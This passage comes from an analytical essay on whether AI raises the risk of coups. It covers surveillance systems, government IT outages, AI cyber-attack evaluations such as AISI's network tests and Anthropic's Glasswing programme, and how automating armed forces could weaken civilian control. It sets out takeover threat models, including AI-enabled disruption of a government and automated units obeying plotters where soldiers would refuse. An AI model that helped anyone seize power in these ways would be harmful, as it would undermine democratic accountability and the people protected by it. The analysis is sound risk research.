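| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud | Scrapped after bias audits |
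| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel | Electoral democracy | Recommending military targets | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Closed autocracy | Flagging residents as security threats | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Electoral autocracy | Face recognition for metro payments | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages, from the idea through procurement, testing and launch to its current state, using audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, journalism and official statements. At each stage they looked for features that helped with any of six authoritarian practices, such as expanding the means of coercion, weakening accountability or punishing people before they had done anything. They found no clear pattern by regime, though they had expected these features to vary significantly between democracies and autocracies.

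The most relevant of these features is the reuse of administrative data. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. It draws on data from public services and passport records, and by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any protest had begun. In Xinjiang, police combined medical, utility and location data with a database of second-hand cars. Collecting this data took advanced technology, but the rules for choosing whom to detain were simple, so the system did not need a very capable model to be repressive.

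Oversight was also weak under both kinds of government. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and the security services. British police operators have wide discretion over facial recognition because no specific law regulates it. Safeguards that depend on human users also often failed. American police must record why they search Flock's data, but investigators found reasons too vague to audit. The Israeli army said analysts checked that Lavender's recommendations complied with international law, but according to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each one and checked only that the target was male.

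Centralised systems were the easiest for executives to direct, but scattered ones were also vulnerable. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the data belong to the businesses, residents' associations and other customers who collect them. A usurper in Washington would therefore have no central point of control. Yet federal agencies have already used informal sharing arrangements to get around state laws, which suggests that divided ownership would be a weak obstacle.

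The study cannot show that the type of regime makes no difference. It looked only for features that help authoritarian practice, leaving those that restrain it for later work. Its six hand-picked systems are also too few for a general comparison, and their outcomes varied widely. In tests before the pilot, developers found that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Amsterdam disclosed the pilot's results and scrapped the system after a series of bias audits. Nobody has done anything comparable with the platform in Xinjiang. None of the six cases involves a coup. They show that those in power can turn such systems against opponents, but not whether a newcomer could do so within days of seizing office.

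### If AI makes capacity cheap

State capacity therefore protects most against an incumbent who wants to take over, provided it consists of impartial officials who are hard to dismiss. There is only weak evidence that it protects against officers who plan a coup, though being able to pay the army may help. A capable state is most useful to somebody who already holds office or can quickly persuade officials to obey, which again favours self-coups over coups.

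AI could upset this pattern because the studies measure officials' ability to carry out orders together with their willingness to refuse illegal ones. A state has traditionally needed to recruit and train a large professional staff to administer a country well, and staff hired on merit may refuse illegal orders. The V-Dem indicators of administrative capacity mostly describe the qualities behind such refusals: merit, impartiality, honesty and respect for law. An AI system that assesses taxes, pays pensions and monitors the streets would help the state carry out orders without necessarily adding any willingness to refuse illegal ones. A government that replaced its officials with such systems might become more effective while losing its protection against a takeover. The historical correlation between good administration and democratic survival would then be a poor guide to the risk of a coup.

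Cheaper surveillance could have a similar effect. Sania and colleagues cite research indicating that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed to watch a population. The saving may change little in an established autocracy, which can already afford enough informers. It matters more to elected leaders in poor countries who want to remove their opponents but lack the staff. Their states may have survived as imperfect democracies partly because no government could fully control them, and AI might remove that limit before the courts or the civil service grow stronger.

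The same technology could also make some coups less likely. If it helped a poor government collect taxes, the government could pay soldiers on time and keep services running through an economic crisis. Whether it made a self-coup easier would depend on who could give the system orders. If an independent auditor can inspect a pension system and a court can order payments to resume, the system adds capacity without giving the president much new power. But if the president's office can change the list of recipients on its own, the president can cut off an opponent's pension without needing any clerk to agree.

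## Does concentrated digital infrastructure make power easier to seize?

In September 2025 a battery fire in one South Korean government building disrupted hundreds of public services, from post office deliveries to the website for booking cremations. Dependence on concentrated digital infrastructure is second on callumzc's list of characteristics that make a state vulnerable, because attackers who need to hit fewer targets need fewer people. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish whether stopping a government's services helps anyone replace that government. Several governments have lost enough of their systems to provide some evidence.

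### A building, a shared system or a foreign company

Services can depend on the same building, the same software or the same foreign company, and these dependencies fail in different ways.

A fire at South Korea's state data centre in Daejeon directly damaged only 96 of the 647 government systems housed there, but it forced hundreds of services offline (Lee, 2025, *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*). The systems were concentrated in one building, and an up-to-date copy of all of them in another city, ready to take over, would have prevented most of the disruption.

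A copy helps much less when the weak point is a shared system, such as a login page or an identity register that other services rely on, because copies of flawed software have the same flaw. Albania depended on a shared system of this kind. In May 2022 its government closed most of the counters where people applied for documents and moved applications to a single online portal, e-Albania. Attackers disrupted the portal that July.

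A foreign supplier can withdraw a working service. The US order of June 2026 that made Anthropic shut off its Fable model also covered Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reported that this halted the South Korean government's part in a programme for finding software flaws. The order lasted eighteen days, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Before it ended, the US let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, as GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* reported.

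The interruption seems to have done little visible harm, probably because few governments used the models for anything that had to work every day. A government that relied on one to assess benefit claims would have had to find another way to assess them within a few hours.

### The Herfindahl index and what it misses

Economists measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. It runs from nearly 0, when there are many tiny suppliers, to 1, when there is only one. Suppose three companies run 70%, 20% and 10% of a government's workloads. The index is

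0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

With four equal suppliers it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

These numbers have a fairly concrete meaning. Suppose each supplier has a probability *q* of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The government should then expect to lose a fraction *q* of its workloads on average, however it divides them. Dividing them up makes it less likely to lose most of them at once. If *H* is the index, the variance of the loss is

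*q*(1 − *q*)*H*.

When *q* is 1%, the loss varies more with the three unequal suppliers (a standard deviation of about 7.3% of workloads) than with the four equal ones (about 5.0%).

Independence is the doubtful assumption. If the failures of any two suppliers have a correlation of *ρ*, then *H* in the formula becomes

*H* + *ρ*(1 − *H*).

Four equal suppliers with a correlation of 0.5 score 0.625, which is worse than three unequal suppliers that fail independently. If all four rent space in one building and it burns down, *ρ* and the score are both 1, the same score as a single supplier. A government can't see this risk from market shares alone, so it would have to recalculate the index by building and by shared software to know how exposed it is.

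AI could matter mainly through *ρ*. Breaking into four suppliers used to take four efforts, each with its own specialists and delays. If one model can work on all four at once, the suppliers are more likely to fail in the same week, even though their market shares have not changed. Having several suppliers would then protect a country less than the index implies.

The index also counts all workloads equally, while an attacker can choose which ones to target. A population register may account for a tiny share of a government's computing even though losing it would do the most damage. Using more suppliers can also make a service more fragile if it needs all of them. If paying a pension requires an identity check from one company, a record from another and a bank connection from a third, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the payment has nearly a 3% chance of failing.

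### Five governments that lost their systems

| Country and date | Cause | What stopped | For how long | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, April 2022 | Criminal ransomware | Tax and customs systems, later health records | About two months for tax and customs | New president took office on schedule and declared an emergency |
| Albania, July 2022 | Attack blamed on Iran | Online public services, and border systems in a second attack | Mostly days | Government stayed and broke off relations with Iran |
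| Indonesia, June 2024 | Criminal ransomware | Services of more than 200 public bodies, including airport immigration | Days for immigration, weeks for others | A senior official resigned, and the presidency changed hands on schedule |
| South Korea, September 2025 | Fire | 709 systems | 95 days for full restoration | President apologised, and parliament funded repairs |
| United Kingdom, November 2026 | Cyber attack, apparently using AI | Online benefit and pension services | Six days for the main benefits platform, longer for others | Prime minister ordered reviews |

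Costa Rica comes closest to the disruption pathway. The criminal group Conti struck in the weeks between a presidential election and the inauguration, one of the best times to create confusion about who is in charge. When the government refused to pay, Conti announced that it meant to overthrow the government and urged Costa Ricans to take to the streets. The threat was probably meant to increase pressure for a ransom. Conti also had no known faction inside the state ready to take over, and Costa Rica had abolished its army in the late 1940s, so no military units could change sides. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on his first day, which gave his government more freedom to act.

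Indonesia was also waiting for a new president when ransomware hit its temporary national data centre. Most of the data there had no backup, which embarrassed the ministry responsible, and many people signed a petition calling for the minister to resign. He stayed, but a director general resigned. The attackers later apologised and released the decryption key for free.

South Korea had the longest outage. Three days after the fire, 62 of the 647 affected systems were working again, according to the South China Morning Post. Officials later raised the count of affected systems to 709, of which about 450 were back by late October, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that civil servants lost a shared drive that had no backup and that their email stopped working.

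The fire came less than ten months after a South Korean president had declared martial law, and the country was still bitterly divided over it. If a long outage could bring down the government of a polarised democracy, it might reasonably have done so there, but the government survived. President Lee Jae-myung apologised, police booked five people for negligence, and the National Assembly approved 343.4 billion won, largely for disaster recovery. Officials without email used private messaging apps, and the state could still give instructions despite losing a great many services.

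The British case matters because the attackers apparently used AI. The Department for Work and Pensions detected an intrusion attempt on the night of 26 November 2026 and took several services offline as a precaution, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The length of the outage therefore partly reflects the department's caution, and payments continued throughout. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reported on 2 December that the platform for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, was back but pension services were still offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding, and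 nobody has publicly identified the attackers or their motive.

None of the five outages helped anyone take power. They are evidence against the idea that losing digital services is enough to topple a government, even at an awkward moment. They are much weaker evidence about whether an outage would help plotters who already have troops, because the attackers' motives were money, revenge or unknown, and the Korean fire was an accident. The effect of an outage on an actual coup is easier to see in Turkey and Myanmar.

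### Turkey in 2016 and Myanmar in 2021

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to seize power. Soldiers captured the state broadcaster, TRT, and made a presenter read their statement on air. According to Singh, this is what plotters should do, and in the 1960s it might have been enough. But Turkey had many private channels and tens of millions of smartphones. Soon after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared by video call on one of these channels, CNN Türk, and asked people to go out into the streets. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, also told the media that the plotters were a small group. Officers who had been waiting to see who would win now had good reason to expect the coup to fail.

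The plotters tried to stop the broadcasts by attacking the national satellite operator's ground station near Ankara and later sending soldiers into CNN Türk's studio, but by then the message had already aired. They probably wanted the phone network to keep working, because some of them were using WhatsApp to coordinate the coup.

Turkey is the best evidence that concentration can matter. If every channel and phone had depended on one facility, and the plotters had captured it, Erdoğan would have found it much harder to prove that he was free and still giving orders. But it is only one case, and the plotters had other problems. They failed to capture Erdoğan, they seem to have started hours earlier than planned, and most of the army never joined them.

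Myanmar's army had fewer difficulties when it seized power on 1 February 2021. Before dawn, soldiers detained Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader, and President Win Myint. Phone and internet connections failed across much of the country, and by morning connectivity had dropped to roughly half its normal level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. The state broadcaster went off the air, and an army-owned channel then announced a state of emergency.

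Myanmar had four mobile operators: a state company, one partly owned by the army, and subsidiaries of a Norwegian and a Qatari company. Although the market was fairly diverse by ownership, whoever controlled the ministry and the army could order all four to block a website or shut down, because they all needed licences and had staff within reach of soldiers. The Herfindahl index doesn't measure this kind of concentration either.

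The blackout may have stopped politicians from warning one another and delayed the first protests. It probably didn't decide the outcome, since the commander-in-chief led the coup himself and his soldiers already held the country's leaders. The army let most connections return within a day, then blocked Facebook and, as protests grew, imposed a near-total shutdown the following weekend. Huge crowds protested anyway, and civil servants and bank staff went on strike. The coup succeeded by the usual test of holding power for at least seven days, but the army spent the following years fighting a civil war.

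### Disrupting a government and replacing it

Replacing a government requires getting soldiers and officials to obey, which an attacker cannot do just by disrupting the government's systems. The ransomware group Conti was able to stop Costa Rica's customs system, but this did not give it the authority to appoint customs officers.

An outage in concentrated digital infrastructure could still help plotters who already have troops, because they often need the rest of the army to do nothing for a few hours. Suppose, for illustration, that loyal commanders act against a coup 90% of the time if they receive orders from the government, but only 40% of the time if they hear nothing. If the coup fails whenever they act and otherwise succeeds, the outage raises its chance of success from 10% to 60%. Hackers without troops would have almost no chance even with an outage, because they would have no force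 to seize power with while the army stood by.

The relevant infrastructure is what the government uses to reach its commanders and the public. A country could run all its benefits through one data centre and still have several independent ways for the president to reach the army. Another could have hardly any online services but depend on a single mobile network and one television transmitter. The second country would be more vulnerable during a coup, even though a measure of digital government would rank it as less digitally dependent. Modernisation is therefore less closely linked to vulnerability than the disruption pathway assumes.

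Plotters who succeed also have to deal with the damage they caused. They need banks to open, payroll to run and ministries to function, and the Korean fire showed that some data can be lost permanently. A group that wanted to govern would have to cause an outage it could quickly reverse, which is harder than causing one. Ransomware groups, which don't seek to govern, can restore systems if they keep the decryption key.

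Concentrated digital infrastructure probably helps a self-coup more than a coup against the government, because a leader in office already has the state's central controls. A president who wants to silence the opposition may be able to order operators to shut down their networks, without any hacking, and to reconnect them when it suits him. If the country's traffic passes through a few companies that depend on the government for their licences, he has few people to persuade.

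### How capable AI is at cyber operations

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one test, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted callumzc's first post, became the first AI to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on an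 industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

By December, AI models had solved a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title got through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

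The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI responded to the attack. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, since it did not try every way of improving their performance.

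The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, IBTimes UK reports. So far, the attackers have exploited known kinds of weakness and could do nothing that ordinary attackers could not, but they have worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. This fits the objection from the hacker who replied to callumzc, that skill at finding flaws was never the main obstacle. It also fits the idea that AI makes simultaneous failures more likely, since somebody attacking many systems at once would need speed and low cost.

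These results make the technical steps of the disruption pathway considerably more plausible than they were in May. No evaluation has tested whether a model could keep a national government from communicating with its army, or whether soldiers would then obey somebody else.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, the scheme that let selected defenders check their own software with Mythos, began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries, with more coverage of power, water and healthcare. The company did not name the countries, but Business Today (2026) repeats a partial list from the Financial Times:

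- Europe: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea
- North America: Canada
- International bodies: NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency

India is the only country on the list that is not rich, and no country on it is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. South Korea is the only one of the five countries in the table of outages that is also on the list, though Britain had access through AISI. Albania might get some help through NATO. Costa Rica and Indonesia are not on the list, although both had already suffered serious attacks. A country is listed if any organisation there had access, and that organisation could be a phone manufacturer rather than the government.

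A government that gains access to a company's AI model also becomes dependent on that company. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reports that India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, later obtained Mythos but has run only small, controlled tests because officials were wary of exposing sensitive data to a model on somebody else's servers. The newspaper also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. A foreign government could reasonably hesitate to ask the same company to search its systems for weaknesses.

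In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader scheme with three levels of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Ordinary security teams can apply for the lowest level, and Anthropic hopes to answer within days. The highest level covers tests of power grids, telecoms and government administrative networks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for it (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). A foreign government that wants this level of access to defend its own administrative networks therefore needs, in effect, US government approval.

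Access has nevertheless spread further than callumzc expected in May. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that even an email company in Jaipur says it has the version released in November. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. When a company repairs a flaw in a widely used product, every government that installs the update is safer, even if nobody in the country has used Mythos. These updates don't protect software that a government wrote for itself. A modernised state that built its own tax and identity systems but has no access to the best models would therefore lose more than a state that bought standard products or has few systems to defend.

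Glasswing also gives a private company considerable influence over who can defend themselves. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* accepts that Anthropic seems to be behaving responsibly, but suggests that plotters might try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever company controls the best AI. A reader commenting on the post compared Mythos to the radio station in Libya's 1969 coup, because others have a reason to capture it as long as only one group has it. The comparison is imperfect, since Mythos doesn't let plotters speak to the whole country as a radio station does. The same reader also asked whether somebody with access might keep a valuable flaw secret or sell it, which one dishonest employee at one partner could do without capturing anything.

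### How long defenders have

Restricting access to a model helps only until similar models become available to everyone. Open-weight models matter most here, since anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them later, and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI found that two leading open models of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

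If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. An open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, would follow between January and April 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating from its figures this way, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances and open models may take longer to match them. The comparison on simulated networks also used fewer tests than the one on narrower tasks. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

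Suppose an open model that attackers can use is released six months after an equivalent closed model, and a government needs four months with either one to find and repair the most serious flaws in its systems. If the government has access to the closed model from the start, it finishes two months before the open model is released. If it gets access after three months, it is exposed for one month. If it never gets access, it can start only when the open model is released, so it is exposed for four months. Early access reduces exposure in this example, but even an excluded government can begin repairs once the open model is available.

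Repair time can matter even more than early access. A government that has access from the first day but takes a year to repair its systems will be exposed for six months, longer than an excluded government that finishes its repairs in four months. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. If a ministry has two overworked engineers and a tax system whose original programmers have retired, joining Glasswing would mostly add to the list of flaws it has to fix.

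## Does civilian control survive the automation of armed forces?

Plotters who shut down a government's computers still need soldiers to obey them, or at least to stay in barracks. This is why callumzc lists weak civilian control of the armed forces as a source of vulnerability. Civilian control means that soldiers accept lawful civilian authority. It matters for conventional coups, since military influence in government was the strongest predictor in the LSE students' model. But it depends on how officers and soldiers behave, so replacing them with machines could weaken it even if no law changes.

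### What civilian control rests on

Constitutions specify who commands the army and who can declare an emergency, and many countries restrict the use of soldiers against citizens. In South Korea, the president can declare martial law but must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Officers can use such a rule to determine which orders are valid, but it works only if enough of them act on it.

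Whether armed forces stay under civilian control depends partly on professional norms. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that the safest army is a professional one, whose officers have their own expertise and leave politics to politicians. Samuel Finer objected in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professional officers may come to believe they serve the nation rather than the government of the day, which can give them a reason to stage a coup.

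Many governments also divide command so that no single general can move every unit near the capital. Soldiers can refuse orders as well. Most armies require them to obey lawful orders and expect them to reject plainly criminal ones. Open refusal is dangerous, so soldiers more often stall by asking for the order in writing or waiting for a superior to call back. Two recent plots failed largely because people refused or stalled.

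### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. He had called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, and several later testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). A military decree then banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Soldiers and police surrounded the assembly building, because the assembly could end martial law if enough members got inside to vote.

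An officer at the Capital Defence Command, which controlled the restricted airspace over central Seoul, delayed the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. Yoon disputes this. Soldiers got in through broken windows, but assembly staff slowed them with furniture and fire extinguishers, and most soldiers used little force.

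Others held back more deliberately. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that his superior had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, and that he told the troops following him to stop before a bridge over the Han river. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that he did not help track down politicians on an arrest list. Meanwhile, lawmakers climbed fences and pushed through the cordon. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law, and the cabinet lifted it before dawn.

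The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It said the assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Divided command contributed less, since the heads of the special forces, the Capital Defence Command and military counterintelligence all went along with the plan to some extent, and much of the resistance came from their subordinates.

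Yoon's bodyguards were more obedient. When investigators came to arrest him in January 2025, the Presidential Security Service blocked them with barricades (The Korea Herald, *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*). Its preparations included barbed wire and practice at forming human chains (The Straits Times, *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence*). A small force loyal to one man delayed the arrest for nearly two weeks, until most of the guards stood aside at the second attempt.

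In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest, bypassing the cabinet and related offences. A district court had sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The appeal court will rule on the insurrection case on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

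The remaining case concerns drones that prosecutors said Yoon had sent over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence for this from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). His former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, also received 23 years, and the former counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, received ten. Yoon's lawyers have said the flights were a response to North Korea's rubbish-carrying balloons.

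The drone flights went ahead, but the attempt to occupy the assembly failed. One likely reason is that a covert drone operation needs few people, and none of them has to confront lawmakers in person. The drones still had human operators, who could in principle have refused.

### Brazil, 2022 and 2023

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022 but stayed in office until the end of the year. In December he and his defence minister, Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, showed the heads of the armed forces drafts of a decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result.

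The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, refused to take part. Baptista Júnior testified that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, had offered his troops to Bolsonaro. He also said that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him, though Freire Gomes gave a milder version. The navy's support was of little use without the army, which has most of Brazil's soldiers.

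According to prosecutors, a smaller group of officers with special forces training planned to kill Lula, his running mate and the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes, and some of them were in position near Moraes's home one evening in mid-December before they called it off. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the government buildings in Brasília. Many hoped the army would intervene. It did not, but soldiers stopped police from clearing the protesters' camp outside army headquarters that night. Lula dismissed the new army commander two weeks later.

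The two commanders' motives are hard to establish. They may have acted on principle. But American officials had also spent months telling Brazilian officers that the United States would not accept a coup, and according to Singh, officers stay out of a coup they expect to fail.

A panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro on 11 September 2025 of leading the plot and sentenced him to 27 years and 3 months, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Lawmaker Sees Deal in Bolsonaro Law* (2026). It also convicted Garnier, Nogueira and two other senior officers. Before then, Brazil's armed forces had rarely faced punishment for political interference. Bolsonaro has served his sentence under house arrest since March 2026 because of his health, according to La Prensa's *Supremo de Brasil juzgará en diciembre ley que reduciría pena*.

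Congress passed a law to shorten these sentences and overrode Lula's veto in April 2026. The law requires judges to take the heavier of the penalties for attempting a coup and for attempting to abolish democratic rule, and raise it by between a sixth and a half, instead of adding the two together (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms*, 2026). La Prensa cites estimates that Bolsonaro could leave the strictest prison regime within two to four years under the law. Moraes suspended it in May until the full court could rule (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court Sets Vote on Riot Sentence Law*, 2026). Voting began on 4 December and runs until the 15th. Two justices had backed the law by the end of the first day (Petrov, *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts*, 2026).

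Long prison sentences for officers who obey illegal orders give other officers a reason to stall, but do not deter automated systems. If one official can direct many machines, the courts can deter only that official, who may already expect to go to prison if the coup fails.

### Research on guarding against coups

Rulers who do not trust their armies have other ways to prevent coups, which political scientists call coup-proofing. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia did this. They gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own community, ran several security agencies that spied on the army and on one another, and built a parallel force outside the regular army. That force only had to hold off disloyal units near the capital for long enough, not defeat the whole army.

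In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin used data on 110 countries to test whether counterbalancing, the use of parallel forces, prevents coups. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed where such forces existed, partly because their members had their own reasons to resist. She found no good evidence that parallel forces made attempts less common. Creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year, apparently because officers resented losing money and status. Resistance can also turn a coup into a civil war.

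Suppose a state has the average 4% yearly chance of a coup attempt and each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so the yearly risk of a successful coup is 2%. A new palace guard cuts the success rate to 30% but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The risk rises to 8% × 30% = 2.4% that year, then falls to 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the risk could be highest while an army is still being automated, because officers who expect robots to replace them may attempt a coup while they still have troops.

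Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) examines a problem behind all of these methods: an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. In Niger, the head of the presidential guard overthrew the elected president in 2023, and in August 2026 the guard defended the resulting junta against mutinous soldiers. Paine adds that an army can also be disloyal by standing aside while a popular movement removes the ruler. A professional army can expect to survive under the next government, so it has less reason to fight for the current one. A ruler who fears an uprising may therefore prefer a less competent army whose fate depends on his own.

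Automated forces could free a ruler from this choice between competence and loyalty, because they can be competent yet have no future of their own to protect. A ruler could rely on them unusually well against generals, and just as well against a parliament.

### Three commanders

How much automation helps a plotter depends on how likely people are to obey. Suppose a coup needs three particular units, and each commander obeys the order with probability *p* = 0.2, independently of the others. All three obey with probability

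0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If one unit is automated and certain to obey, only two commanders have to agree, and the chance rises to 0.2² = 4%. With two automated units it is 20%.

Each automated unit therefore multiplies the chance that all three units obey the plotters by 1/*p*. This is a factor of 5 when *p* is 0.2 but only 1.25 when *p* is 0.8, so automation helps plotters most where civilian control is strongest. Without automation, all three commanders obey 51.2% of the time in the army with *p* = 0.8, which is 64 times as often as in the army with *p* = 0.2. Automating one unit in each army reduces this ratio to 16, automating two reduces it to 4, and automating all three makes the chance the same in both armies.

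The assumption of independence is unrealistic because commanders attend the same academies, watch the same broadcasts and phone one another. Suppose that one time in five the order looks legitimate and likely to prevail, and each commander then obeys with probability 0.8. Otherwise, each obeys with probability 0.05. Each commander still obeys 20% of the time on average, but all three now obey together 10.3% of the time. If the commanders always made the same choice, the chance that they all obey would be 20% however many units were automated, as long as at least one commander remained.

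| Automated units | Commanders decide independently | Commanders partly influenced by the same events | Commanders always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 10.3% | 20% |
| One | 4% | 13% | 20% |
| Two | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The more alike commanders are, the less protection against a coup comes from having several of them, and the less is lost when machines replace the first few. The refusals in Seoul and Brasília were probably partly independent. Two of Brazil's three service chiefs refused and one apparently did not, so they were not simply copying one another.

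Automation could also change what the remaining commanders do. If an automated unit seizes the television station, officers who see it may conclude that the coup is winning. If that raises each commander's chance of obeying from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that a coup with one automated unit succeeds rises from 4% to 16% in the independent case. But the coup cannot succeed if it needs the automated unit and that unit is certain to refuse an illegal order. The example leaves out resistance from other units, which De Bruin's findings suggest often defeats coups.

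### How far armed forces are automated in 2026

No army is known to have automated units of the kind in this example. Armed forces commonly use AI for desk work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the American military's uses of Anthropic's model, Claude. Armies also use partly autonomous weapons on the battlefield. In Ukraine, humans still pilot most drones, but some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to the target when jamming cuts the connection. Ground robots carry supplies, lay mines and sometimes fire guns, usually under remote control.

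Amodei argues that frontier AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Pentagon policy does not ban such weapons, but requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. At a federal appeals court hearing about Claude in May 2026, one judge called the model "a fundamental black box" and another said that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. It is therefore a simplification to assume that an automated unit would be certain to obey a plotter. A system that misread its orders halfway through a coup could ruin it.

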